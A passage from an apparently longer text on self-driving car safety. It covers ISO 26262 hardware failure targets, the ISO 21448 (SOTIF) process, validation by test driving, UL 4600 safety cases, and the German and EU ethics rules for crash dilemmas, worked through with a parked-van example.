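Each level sets limits on random hardware failures, such as a chip or connection breaking in service. The second column in this table gives the maximum rate of failures that would violate the safety goal. The third gives the largest share of the hardware's failure rate that may come from faults that could violate the goal on their own.

| Level | Maximum rate per hour | Maximum share from single faults |
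|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target | No target |
| ASIL B | 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁷ | 3% |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 1% |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in 100 million hours. Over a working life of 10,000 hours, which ISO 26262 uses as an example, one car in 10,000 would lose its brakes this way. Three million robotaxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year at an average of 20 mph, would drive 7.5 billion hours annually, so a fleet exactly at the limit would have 75 such failures a year.

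The target is hard to meet without backup and regular checks. Suppose a car has two independent brake channels, each of which fails once in a million hours. If the first failure could stay hidden for all 10,000 hours of the car's life, the rate of losing both would be roughly

10⁻⁶ per hour × 10⁻⁶ per hour × 10,000 hours = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which only just reaches the limit. If a self-test finds the first failure within an hour and the car then stops, the rate falls to 10⁻¹² per hour. But if 1% of each channel's failures came from a shared power supply, that cause alone would disable both channels 10⁻⁸ times per hour, however often the car tested them.

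These limits leave out several causes of brake failure. Becker and colleagues note that purely mechanical faults are outside the scope of ISO 26262, so a cracked brake hose doesn't count towards the total. Software errors don't count either, because software doesn't wear out at random. A programming error is present from the start, and it can affect every car in a fleet at once. Schildbach adds that a second version of a program gives little protection, since independent teams tend to make the same mistakes. ISO 26262 therefore regulates how companies develop and test software instead of setting a failure rate for it.

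Brake failure, which the Moral Machine and many other dilemmas assume, is therefore an event that engineers must guard against to the strictest level. Even if brake hardware failed at the limit and every failure led to a forced choice, this would cause only 10⁻⁸ forced choices per hour. The illustrative fault tree calculation gave 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times as many, for a car with no faults driving at 50 km/h. The figures in that calculation were invented, but its result would have to be a thousand times too high for hardware brake failures to be an equally common cause.

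Compliance with ISO 26262 shows that a maker analysed the loss of braking and calculated that its design meets the target, but not that the brakes actually fail that rarely. Schrade quotes the standard's caution that the hardware figure has no "absolute significance" but is useful for comparing designs. Makers can sometimes rely on field experience instead of the full process, but for ASIL D they must then show fewer than one incident in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that, a maker would need about three billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven 300 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate them.

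### Keeping forced choices below an acceptable rate

Johansson and Nilsson applied the same reasoning to forced choices. They argued that a self-driving car, like any safety-critical product, must be designed so that such situations are acceptably improbable. Which surprises the car can handle without hurting anyone depends partly on how it is driving, so they required it to judge its own ability and drive accordingly. Engineers would then limit the risk of a surprise exceeding that ability, just as they limit the risk of violating any other safety goal. Johansson and Nilsson concluded that the trolley problem is no reason to keep self-driving cars off the road if the remaining risk is as low as the risks people already accept from vehicle electronics.

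A brake fault shows how this might work. In the earlier examples, a car with sound brakes needed about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it loses one circuit and can brake at only 2.6 m/s², the legal minimum, it needs 44 metres. It can stop within 21 metres again only if it slows to about 33 km/h. A car that slows promptly can handle the same surprises as before, at least those where stopping is enough.

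Other limits on the car's ability are harder to measure. The car needs an estimate of its tyres' maximum grip, but it can't measure this directly without braking or steering hard enough to reach it. It also needs estimates of how far ahead its sensors can see and how often they miss someone within that distance. Finally, it needs to estimate how likely people are to step out on a particular street, which depends on what is behind the parked vans. Fleet records can supply averages for similar streets, but they are little help in predicting surprises that no car in the fleet has encountered.

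A car that overestimates its ability can lose most of the benefit. Suppose a car would meet 10⁻⁸ forced choices per hour if it judged its ability correctly, but it is overconfident 1% of the time, and during those hours the rate is 10⁻⁵. Its overall rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly ten times the target. To keep the overall rate within twice the target, the car could be overconfident for no more than about one hour in a thousand.

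Making that estimate part of the car's design also affects what counts as a malfunction. Under ISO 26262, a malfunction includes behaviour that departs from the design intent. If the design requires the car to stay within its ability, then a car that drives too fast because of a faulty sensor has malfunctioned. But the standard doesn't cover the hazard when the specification permits too high a speed, because the car is then behaving as designed.

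The ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would be very demanding if applied to forced choices. On the fault tree's invented figures, the rate for a car already driving at 30 km/h would have to fall by another factor of 40, for instance by slowing further beside parked vans and keeping one side clear. Proving that the car met the target would be harder still, because a company would need 300 million hours without a forced choice to be 95% confident of it. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to cover those hours. Schildbach rejects such brute-force testing as unworkable, partly because, strictly speaking, engineers could not change the system while the test was running.

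Johansson and Nilsson's design method is sound, because a car that slows down when its abilities are limited will face fewer forced choices, whatever the exact target. Their conclusion about acceptability is weaker, because they assume that people who accept a certain rate of harm from failed electronics will accept the same rate from forced choices.

### Who decides what risk is reasonable

ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". The definition doesn't specify how to identify those concepts or what to do if people disagree about them. In practice, analysts make much of the judgement when they assign ratings, which the standard's tables convert into engineering requirements.

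Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues argue in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* that this leaves the standard open to well-known errors of judgement. People tend to either exaggerate or ignore very small probabilities, such as one in 100 million. They judge how common an accident is by how easily they can recall one. In a survey the paper cites, 90% of drivers believed they were better than average, and similar overconfidence could lead an analyst to rate a hazard as controllable. ISO 26262 sets detailed rules for preventing hardware and software errors, but it does little to prevent errors in judging risk.

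In the brake study, for example, Becker and colleagues could not agree on how well drivers could control a car that accelerates by itself at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. One analyst chose C2 and another C3. A one-step difference can move a hazard from ASIL C to ASIL D, which makes the hardware target ten times stricter. Becker and colleagues published a rating of ASIL C and noted that the analysts had not reached consensus.

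Johnsen and colleagues also point out that people judge equal physical harms differently depending on context. They accept more risk when they have chosen it, and view deaths from carelessness or malice differently from deaths from honest mistakes. This is a problem for Johansson and Nilsson's comparison with vehicle electronics. A pedestrian's family might accept that a chip failed but not that a car followed an instruction to steer towards the pavement, even if both happened equally rarely.

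Defenders of the standards can argue that no engineering committee could settle what a society finds acceptable, and that a written rating at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. The disagreement over C2 and C3 is visible because the process required each analyst to choose a rating. Johnsen and colleagues propose keeping the process and improving it. They suggest that assessors form their judgements independently before combining them, and that expert judgements be adjusted towards public opinion. They would also require makers to disclose the remaining risk, justify it and plan to keep reducing it. Regulators can also decide part of what is acceptable, as the UN did when it required automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human.

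This reply is convincing about the total amount of risk, but less so about how that risk is divided. The severity rating measures how badly people may be hurt, not whether they are passengers or pedestrians. Two cars could therefore have the same ratings and meet the same targets even if one places most of the remaining risk on its passengers and the other on pedestrians. The passengers chose to travel by car, but the pedestrians had no say in its design. If makers had to justify the remaining risk in writing, as Johnsen and colleagues propose, regulators could require them to state and defend how it is divided before the car goes on sale.

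## When nothing is broken and the design is still unsafe

ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a car is safe as long as it works as designed. That assumption can fail on a street lined with parked vans. Suppose a self-driving car is doing 50 km/h, the legal limit, and every part of it works. A child runs out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, with a cyclist on one side of the car and a wall on the other. The car will reach the child before its brakes have much effect, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the cyclist or the wall. It is in this position because it followed its specification, which didn't require it to slow down beside parked vans.

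ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. This means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification or performance is inadequate.

### Why fault-free cars needed their own standard

ISO (2022) gives three examples of how a car without faults can behave dangerously. It may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly or cope badly with unusual sensor input or weather, or its decision-making algorithm may do something people don't expect. All three are especially relevant to machine learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of following written rules.

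The new standard, ISO 21448, also changed the definition of a hazard. ISO 26262 ties a hazard to "malfunctioning" behaviour. ISO 21448 replaces that word with "hazardous", so the definition also covers a car that has no fault but drives too fast for how far it can see ahead.

A bad specification can be considered a kind of design fault, as ISO acknowledges, but engineers find it differently from a programming error. They can find a programming error by comparing the car with its specification. That comparison won't reveal that the specification lacks a rule about parked vans, because the car matches the specification.

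ISO 21448 applies to systems that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret a situation, from automatic emergency braking to full self-driving. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway driving system in a town, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in the standard, and German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

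### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the specification or performance of a system that works as built. ISO's example of a specification insufficiency is a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its specification for following distance is incomplete. A sensor's limited range is a performance insufficiency. The car on the street with the vans could have both kinds. It might set its speed based only on the people it has detected, and its detector might recognise a child only when half the body is visible. If that delays detection by a third of a second, the car travels another 4.6 metres at 50 km/h before it reacts.

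An insufficiency does no harm until the system meets a *triggering condition*, a circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's low accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads it to misread the sign.

The incomplete speed rule works on an open street but produces a dangerous speed beside a parked van, whether or not a child is there, so the van is the triggering condition. Analysts therefore have to estimate both how often the car meets such a van and how often somebody steps out from behind one. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that ISO 21448 requires analysts to allow for a statistical link between the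 two. Residential streets have many parked vans and many children, so multiplying the averages for a whole city would understate the risk.

Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. They suggest defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and defining a hazard simply as a potential source of harm. They also stress that behaviour includes omissions, such as not adjusting one's speed. An analyst who ignored omissions could miss the problem with the vans, because the car does nothing unusual there and just continues at 50 km/h.

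### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a parked van hides a child, and the developers have thought of it | Area 1: a child waits in plain view on the pavement |
| Unknown | Area 3: something the developers never considered hides a child | Area 4: an unfamiliar scene that the car handles well |

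Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. A design change can move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1, and discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. A growing list of known hazards can therefore be a sign of progress. Reichenbächer and colleagues add that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario with severe consequences can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

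### A hidden child, step by step

The work forms a loop, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes clause by clause. The loop starts with the specification, which in this example requires the car to drive at the posted limit and brake for anyone it detects in its path.

Next, analysts look for hazards and decide which need further work. Under ISO 21448, they may set a hazard aside only if people can generally control it or it causes no harm. The standard doesn't use the integrity levels of ISO 26262. A car passing a van too fast stays on the list, because a child could die and can't be expected to jump clear. Putze and colleagues consider this yes-or-no rating a step backwards from ISO 26262, because it ignores exposure and the standard doesn't explain why it is enough. Ignoring exposure prevents analysts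 from dropping a hazard by guessing that it is rare, but it also leaves them without a ranking. At this stage, analysts also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk.

Engineers then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, tried out one search method, systems-theoretic process analysis, on a driverless car that gets too close to a pedestrian. They began with two hazardous behaviours: the car doesn't brake to a stop for a person in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards a person nearby. From these they derived 12 unsafe commands inside the car's control system and 103 scenarios, with separate cases for a person already in the lane and one who suddenly enters it. They removed 48 scenarios, mostly hardware and communication faults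 that belong to functional safety, and linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that blinds the sensors. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios.

Graubohm and colleagues warn that analysts who miss a hazardous behaviour at the start also miss everything they would have derived from it. Their demonstration covers two hazardous behaviours, and "approaches a hidden spot too fast" is not one of them. In the van example, an analyst who starts from "doesn't brake to a stop" may ask for a faster detector, when a lower speed would help more.

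The next step is to change the design. ISO lists several kinds of measure, including modifying the system, restricting its use and handing control to a person. The last isn't possible in a car with nobody at the wheel. The developers could cap the car's speed according to its distance from the nearest hiding place, at about 28 km/h for a gap of 8 metres. They could also make the car pass a metre further from the van. A child running at 3 metres per second would then be in view for an extra third of a second before entering the car's path, and the highest safe speed would rise to about 34 km/h. Or they could narrow the operational design domain, for example by excluding streets with parking on both sides when schools open and close.

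Engineers repeat the analysis after a design change because the new design may have new hazards. For example, a car that moves away from a parked van also moves closer to oncoming traffic. Some of the old risk also remains, because the car has almost no distance left to stop as it draws level with the front of the van. No useful speed protects a child who runs out at that moment.

When the analysts think the design can meet the criterion, they test it in known scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes building each test from a triggering condition and an operational situation. Here the test could use a van parked on a narrow street at dusk and a machine that pulls a child-sized dummy into the road. In simulation, engineers can vary the size of the van, the light and the speed of the child thousands of times.

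To look for unknown scenarios, engineers vary test conditions at random and drive on real roads for long periods. Suppose a test car passes a builder's skip at 50 km/h because its new speed rule applies only to vehicles. No child is behind the skip, so nothing happens. But an engineer who notices the car's speed in the recording has found an Area 3 scenario, and can extend the rule to anything large enough to hide a child.

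Developers then review all the evidence and decide whether to recommend release. ISO 21448 also requires them to monitor cars in use. As Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, a car can record scenarios that set off an emergency reaction, and developers may have to reconsider the risk when their assumptions no longer hold. For example, a city could make one of those assumptions false by adding parking bays opposite a playground, even though the car has not changed.

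### Acceptance criteria and the limits of test driving

An *acceptance criterion* defines what level of risk is reasonable. ISO 21448 doesn't set a figure, and the criterion need not be a number. Betschinske and colleagues list the usual justifications: the risk is as low as reasonably possible, the system is at least as good as an existing one, it prevents more harm than it causes, or it adds little to the risk of death that people already face. In the standard's worked example, an emergency braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

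Developers also need a *validation target*, which is the evidence that would show that the car meets the criterion. This evidence could be hours of driving without an event. If events happen independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. So after N hours without an event, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

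For a criterion as demanding as the ISO 26262 hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, this again means 300 million hours without an event.

Even a very good car could fail this test. If its true rate were 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten times better than the criterion, the chance of at least one event in 300 million hours would still be 26%. A car only twice as good as the criterion would fail 78% of the time. Engineers could allow for one event, but they would then need about 474 million hours, and they would have to choose that rule in advance. If they planned for 300 million hours and extended the test to 474 million only after an event, the chance of passing a car exactly at the limit would rise from 5% to nearly 8%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. After a failure, depending on its severity, the developers have to modify the system and start a new test.

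The hours must also be representative. Three hundred million hours on motorways would reveal almost nothing about children behind vans.

One way to reduce the burden is to measure something more common than injuries. An annex to ISO 21448 divides the acceptable rate of harm by the chance that a hazardous behaviour leads to it. Suppose developers accept 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour from cars passing hidden spots too fast. Suppose also that in one such pass in 10,000 somebody steps out too close for the car to stop, that nobody can then avoid the collision, and that half the collisions cause serious injury. The acceptable rate of passing too fast is

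10⁻⁸ per hour ÷ (10⁻⁴ × 1 × 0.5) = 2×10⁻⁴ per hour,

or once in 5,000 hours. To demonstrate this, the developers need only 15,000 hours without a pass that is too fast, and no child has to be there.

The saving depends on the invented probabilities, and real ones would need evidence. Putze and colleagues criticise the annex for assuming that developers know the real probabilities from field data. These depend partly on the car, since one that mostly uses main roads meets fewer children. The annex also considers only one hazardous behaviour, but a given injury can usually happen in several ways, and analysts have to add up their probabilities.

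Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten methods of reducing test driving, including this one, simulation and staged scenarios. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Test driving is therefore necessary, but it can't be sufficient for very low rates, so the rest of the case has to come from analysis, design limits and artificial tests.

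### What makes an artificial test informative

Safety engineers test machines in situations they hope will never happen. In a crash test, they drive a car into a barrier at a fixed speed to learn how well it protects its occupants. In *fault injection*, they disable a sensor or corrupt a signal to see whether the car reaches a safe state. ISO also recommends injecting potential triggering conditions, such as a sign that the car might mistake for a vehicle. A crash test is useful even though drivers rarely aim at barriers, because it isn't meant to measure how often cars hit them.

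Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, designed a series of such tests for road approval in Singapore. They start from recorded traffic and estimate how features such as speed and distance vary. They then generate test scenarios, favouring dangerous combinations, and add component failures. Cars that meet preset thresholds in simulation are then tested on a track and on real roads, and approved cars keep sending data to the authorities.

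To be informative, an artificial test should address a hazard that analysts have already identified, so that they know what a failure would mean. The staged van addresses the hazard of driving too fast past spots hidden from view, but only if the test begins early enough for the car to slow down. If the car starts at 50 km/h with the child 8 metres ahead, it hits the child at 48 km/h whatever its software does. If it starts 100 metres before the van, the test can show whether it slows down. Constructed dilemmas for AI agents have the same problem, because the experimenter has removed the harmless options before the run begins.

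The testers also need an estimate of exposure to convert a failure rate in the test into a risk on the road. Suppose a simulation runs 10,000 cases of a child stepping out, half of them within 8 metres of the car, and the car hits the child in 1,000 of these close cases and in none of the others. The raw collision rate is 10%. But if only one child in 200 on real streets steps out that close, the real rate is 20% of 0.5%, or 0.1%. Reporting the 10% as the danger on the road would overstate it by a factor of 100.

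Testers have to set the pass criterion before the test, for the same reason that developers may not extend a test drive after an event. For the staged van, the criterion could be that the car never touches the dummy in 300 runs. By the 3/N rule, passing would give 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such cases.

Finally, a failure should lead to a design change, because a test doesn't make the car safer if its result would change nothing. If the car hits the dummy, the developers lower its speed beside vans, improve the detector or keep it off that street, and then repeat the test.

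### What the definitions leave out

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that both ISO standards define safety too narrowly for cars without drivers. One concern is operation outside the design domain. Pilots are supposed to keep an aircraft out of weather it can't handle, but a driverless car has to detect for itself when it is outside its limits. Suppose its makers have excluded streets with parking on both sides, and the police divert it into one. That exclusion won't protect a child on the street unless the car detects that it is somewhere excluded and responds appropriately.

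ISO 21448 addresses situations outside the design domain more fully than Koopman and Widen's criticism suggests. Betschinske and colleagues note that its hazard analysis explicitly extends beyond that domain, and ISO gives leaving the domain as an example of an event that requires a response. The harder problem, which Koopman and Widen also raise, is that a machine learning system may not detect that a situation is new. If its training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, it might not identify a road worker in yellow as a person.

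They also doubt that developers can find enough of the unknown hazards before release. Suppose ten kinds of hazardous scenario each occur once in a million hours. Developers would expect to find about 63% of them in a million hours of testing, and fixing those would remove 63% of the risk. Now suppose the same total risk comes from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion hours. The same test would reveal about ten, and fixing them would remove only 0.1% of the risk. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to real traffic, but if it is the second, testing would be a poor way to shrink Area 3.

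Other omissions concern harm that the car causes indirectly. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None was definitively linked to an injury, but a robotaxi that stops in its lane to avoid a crash can delay a fire engine. The ISO definitions mainly cover injuries from the car's own behaviour, so that stop can count as a safe state.

A system can also lower average risk while raising it for some people. Koopman and Widen imagine one that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. They expect many people to reject it, and would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one. ISO 21448, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, partly addresses the problem by requiring that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. This requirement could rule out one especially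 dangerous manoeuvre, but it might miss a small extra risk to pedestrians spread over thousands of ordinary ones. Koopman and Widen's proposal handles that case better, but its constraints can conflict. For example, if a car can clear the way for a fire engine only by driving onto a pavement, somebody must decide which constraint takes priority.

### Guidance for AI and for the whole safety argument

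ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles, chiefly those that use machine learning. ISO (2024) explains that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed universal requirements, so the document helps developers build a safety argument for each project. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used for training and testing, and retraining after release. For the street with the vans, developers could require the training data to include enough half-hidden children, at different heights and in different light. They would still need the older standards to identify the hazard, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis.

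These documents are changing. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and work on a technical report about applying it to practical cases began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. ISO is also preparing a second edition of ISO 21448, but it only began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is broader in scope. Koopman and Widen explain that it counts damage to property and the environment as well as injuries, and strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. Its latest edition is the third, from March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that this edition added self-driving trucks. Developers using the standard write a *safety case*, a structured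 argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer defines what "safe" means, so the quality of a safety case depends heavily on who writes it and who checks it.

UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty at release. It requires developers to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the argument still holds in use. One indicator for the street with the vans could be how often cars pass a hidden spot too fast to stop. On the invented figures above, the limit is once in 5,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars drives a combined 5,000 hours every five hours, so if the argument was wrong, the company could find out within days, probably before a child ran out.

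## Rules and arguments about the cases that prevention misses

Even a car that slows down beside every parked van will sometimes be unable to stop in time when a child steps out. Two public bodies in Europe have written rules for such cases. Both put prevention first, as engineers do, but they differ on what the car should do when prevention fails.

### The German rules

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission that wrote it in 2016. A former constitutional court judge chaired the commission, and its members came from philosophy, law, the car industry, consumer groups and the Catholic Church.

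Rule 5 makes the engineer's objection a duty. Manufacturers must design the technology so that critical situations, dilemmas included, do not arise in the first place. The Commission listed ways to do this, such as keeping cars to traffic they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, and building roads that help to prevent hazards. Three more rules apply when this fails:

- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. If a car can prevent an injury by damaging property, it must do so, as far as the technology allows.
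- Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. These depend so much on the particular situation that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

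The Commission itself found exceptions to Rule 7. Damage to property could hurt people, for example if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses power. The Commission kept the rule because engineers can implement it now and it gives the right answer in most cases.

Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims but may allow programming that reduces their number, which appears contradictory. The Commission explained that the programming is chosen before a crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, much like compulsory vaccination. Suppose six people are equally likely to end up in any of six positions in a future crash, with five positions in the car's path and one beside it. Each person has a five in six chance of dying if the car goes straight and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all six would choose the swerve in advance.

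On real roads, people aren't equally likely to be in each of these positions. If the five are usually passengers and the one is usually a pedestrian, someone who always walks is put at greater risk by the rule and gets none of the benefit. The Commission therefore accepted the argument only where the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, a condition that few rules about swerving would meet.

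The Commission's members rejected killing one person to save several, following a 2006 constitutional court ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others. But they could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many survive. In one of their examples, a car on a hillside road can either hit children playing ahead or drive over a cliff. The Commission held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves, which favours the passenger. It also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved, which favours the children, but its rules don't establish which principle takes priority.

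### From excusing drivers to programming cars

Rule 8 draws on how courts treat human drivers. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, based on the circumstances, and the Commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into general instructions in advance.

Lawyers discussed these cases long before self-driving cars. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cites a scenario that the jurist Josef Kohler published in 1915. A car can't stop in time, and the driver can only choose whether to hit the people ahead, to the left or to the right. Kohler argued that a court certainly should not punish the driver. Kirchmair points out that excusing the driver for any choice is no use to a programmer, who has to decide beforehand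 which way thousands of cars will turn.

The Commission's report became the basis for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021. Kirchmair describes the Act as the first attempt at comprehensive regulation of self-driving cars on public roads. It requires these cars to have an accident avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering people, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Act made rule 7 and part of rule 9 law, but it doesn't specify whether a car may endanger one person to spare several. A decree of June 2022 added rules for approving and operating the cars.

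Kirchmair considers this silence a serious gap. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and Kirchmair argues that this duty favours minimising harm, possibly even when that means weighing lives against each other. Kirchmair also argues that legislators must make this decision, because neither companies nor car owners have the authority to make it for everyone else.

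The UN rules of June 2026 don't settle the cases that prevention misses. They use a competent human driver as the benchmark, which is little help for forced choices because courts may excuse competent drivers who make opposite choices.

### The European Union's default

An expert group advising the European Commission tried to avoid writing a separate rule for dilemmas by treating them as a limit case of risk management (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*). A car is always managing several risks at once, and the group considers it hard to identify when this becomes a genuine dilemma. Its recommendations therefore cover how the car distributes risk throughout the journey.

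Their recommendation 5 compares each group's share of the harm with its share of time on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road but 12% of the deaths, three times their share of the hours. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists and give them more space, even if this leaves less space for others, as long as total harm to those others doesn't rise.

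Under Recommendation 6, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car complied with the group's principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if "no reasonable and practicable preceding actions" would have prevented the dilemma. A car that passes a parked van at 50 km/h and hits a child 8 metres ahead would fail this test, because it could have slowed to 28 km/h. A car that had slowed down would probably pass, even if a child ran out right in front of it.

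This gives investigators a question they can answer, and a fault tree of the crash would provide much of the evidence. It is less useful to programmers. They can learn from the test when regulators will accept what a car did, but not what to make it do in the last half second, and a car that has already failed the test still has to do something. Bonnefon and colleagues expect the car's behaviour at that point to emerge from how it distributes risk. A car that gives extra weight to cyclists' safety, for instance, would presumably also steer away from cyclists in an emergency. That amounts to a rule about whom to endanger, even if nobody has written it down. The group seems aware of this, because it asks for public deliberation about what the recommendation implies.

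### Uncertain outcomes

The case for setting dilemmas aside starts from the limited information a car has. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, objects that trolley cases usually allow only two options and assume perfect knowledge and certain results. In the tunnel, a real car might swerve as far as it can without touching the wall, and the child might move just far enough to survive. Trolley cases exclude this option because every choice in them must kill somebody.

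Goodall describes a car that estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that no vehicle is in its blind spot. The chance that she will be in the car's path is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, and the chance of hitting a vehicle by changing lanes is 2%. If the car had no other way to avoid either collision, changing lanes would be the lower risk unless hitting the vehicle was more than about 31 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian.

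Risk management of this kind always produces a recommended action, and investigators can check the calculation after a crash. Strict priorities can work badly. Goodall considers a proposed system in which a car must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would lead to only a mild collision. Germany's rule 7 has the same weakness if engineers apply it without regard to probability, because a car would then have to destroy any amount of property to avoid even a tiny chance of bruising someone.

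Calculating risk still requires a moral judgement. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a vehicle, and the answer determines when the car changes lanes.

### Tyre grip and straight-line braking

Davnall argues that for a single vehicle, physics settles most of these cases. Only the tyres can slow a car or turn it, and their grip is limited. Braking and steering share that grip, so a driver who steers has less left for braking. A driver who needs more grip than the tyres have starts to skid, which reduces the grip further.

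In a simple model, braking deceleration b and sideways acceleration s must satisfy √(b² + s²) ≤ g, where g is the most the tyres can provide. In the earlier tunnel example, g is 7 m/s² and the car is doing 50 km/h when a child falls 15 metres ahead. After a half-second delay, it has 8 metres left. If it uses all its grip for braking, it hits the child at 32 km/h. If it brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it has about 5.7 m/s² left for steering and moves 1.2 metres sideways by the time it reaches the child. That is barely enough to miss somebody in front of the middle of the bumper, and the car is then heading for the wall at 41 km/h. Using all the grip for steering would move it no further sideways, because it would reach the child sooner.

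According to figures Davnall quotes, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. Swerving also makes it harder to predict how the car will hit something. A driver's risk of death is about 3% in a frontal collision at 30 mph, but 25% if the car skids and hits something side-on at that speed.

Davnall adds that a car would need far more information to swerve safely than to brake. It can't count people standing behind others or detect a ditch hidden by the verge. A group of children might jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. Straight-line braking is easier for them to predict, and it needs no data about who they are.

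The physics supports a preference for braking but doesn't prove that braking is always safest. Leaving out reaction time, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs v²/14 metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. If it uses all its grip to steer instead, it needs about 0.76v metres to move 2 metres sideways. Above roughly 38 km/h, steering takes less distance than braking. At 80 km/h, the car needs 35 metres to stop but only 17 to steer around something. This calculation ignores the time needed to turn the wheels and straighten up again, but it shows that a fast car can sometimes steer around a person it can't stop for.

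Davnall's argument against swerving in such cases therefore rests mainly on the danger of losing control and on not knowing what is beside the road. Better sensors and maps would weaken it. The argument also does not show that hitting the child at 32 km/h is better than hitting the wall at 41 km/h. If the swerve were certain to end in a frontal impact, a belted passenger would very probably survive, and swerving might be the less deadly option.

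Davnall acknowledges that the answer is less clear when several vehicles are involved. Braking does little against a heavy truck coming head-on, and if there is enough distance and the kerb is low, it may be better for the car to mount the pavement before braking. In another of Davnall's examples, a tarpaulin blows across the road while a large truck follows close behind. Braking as hard as possible may cause the truck to hit the car from behind, when the only thing in front of the car is a sheet of plastic.

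### Everyday driving and safety requirements

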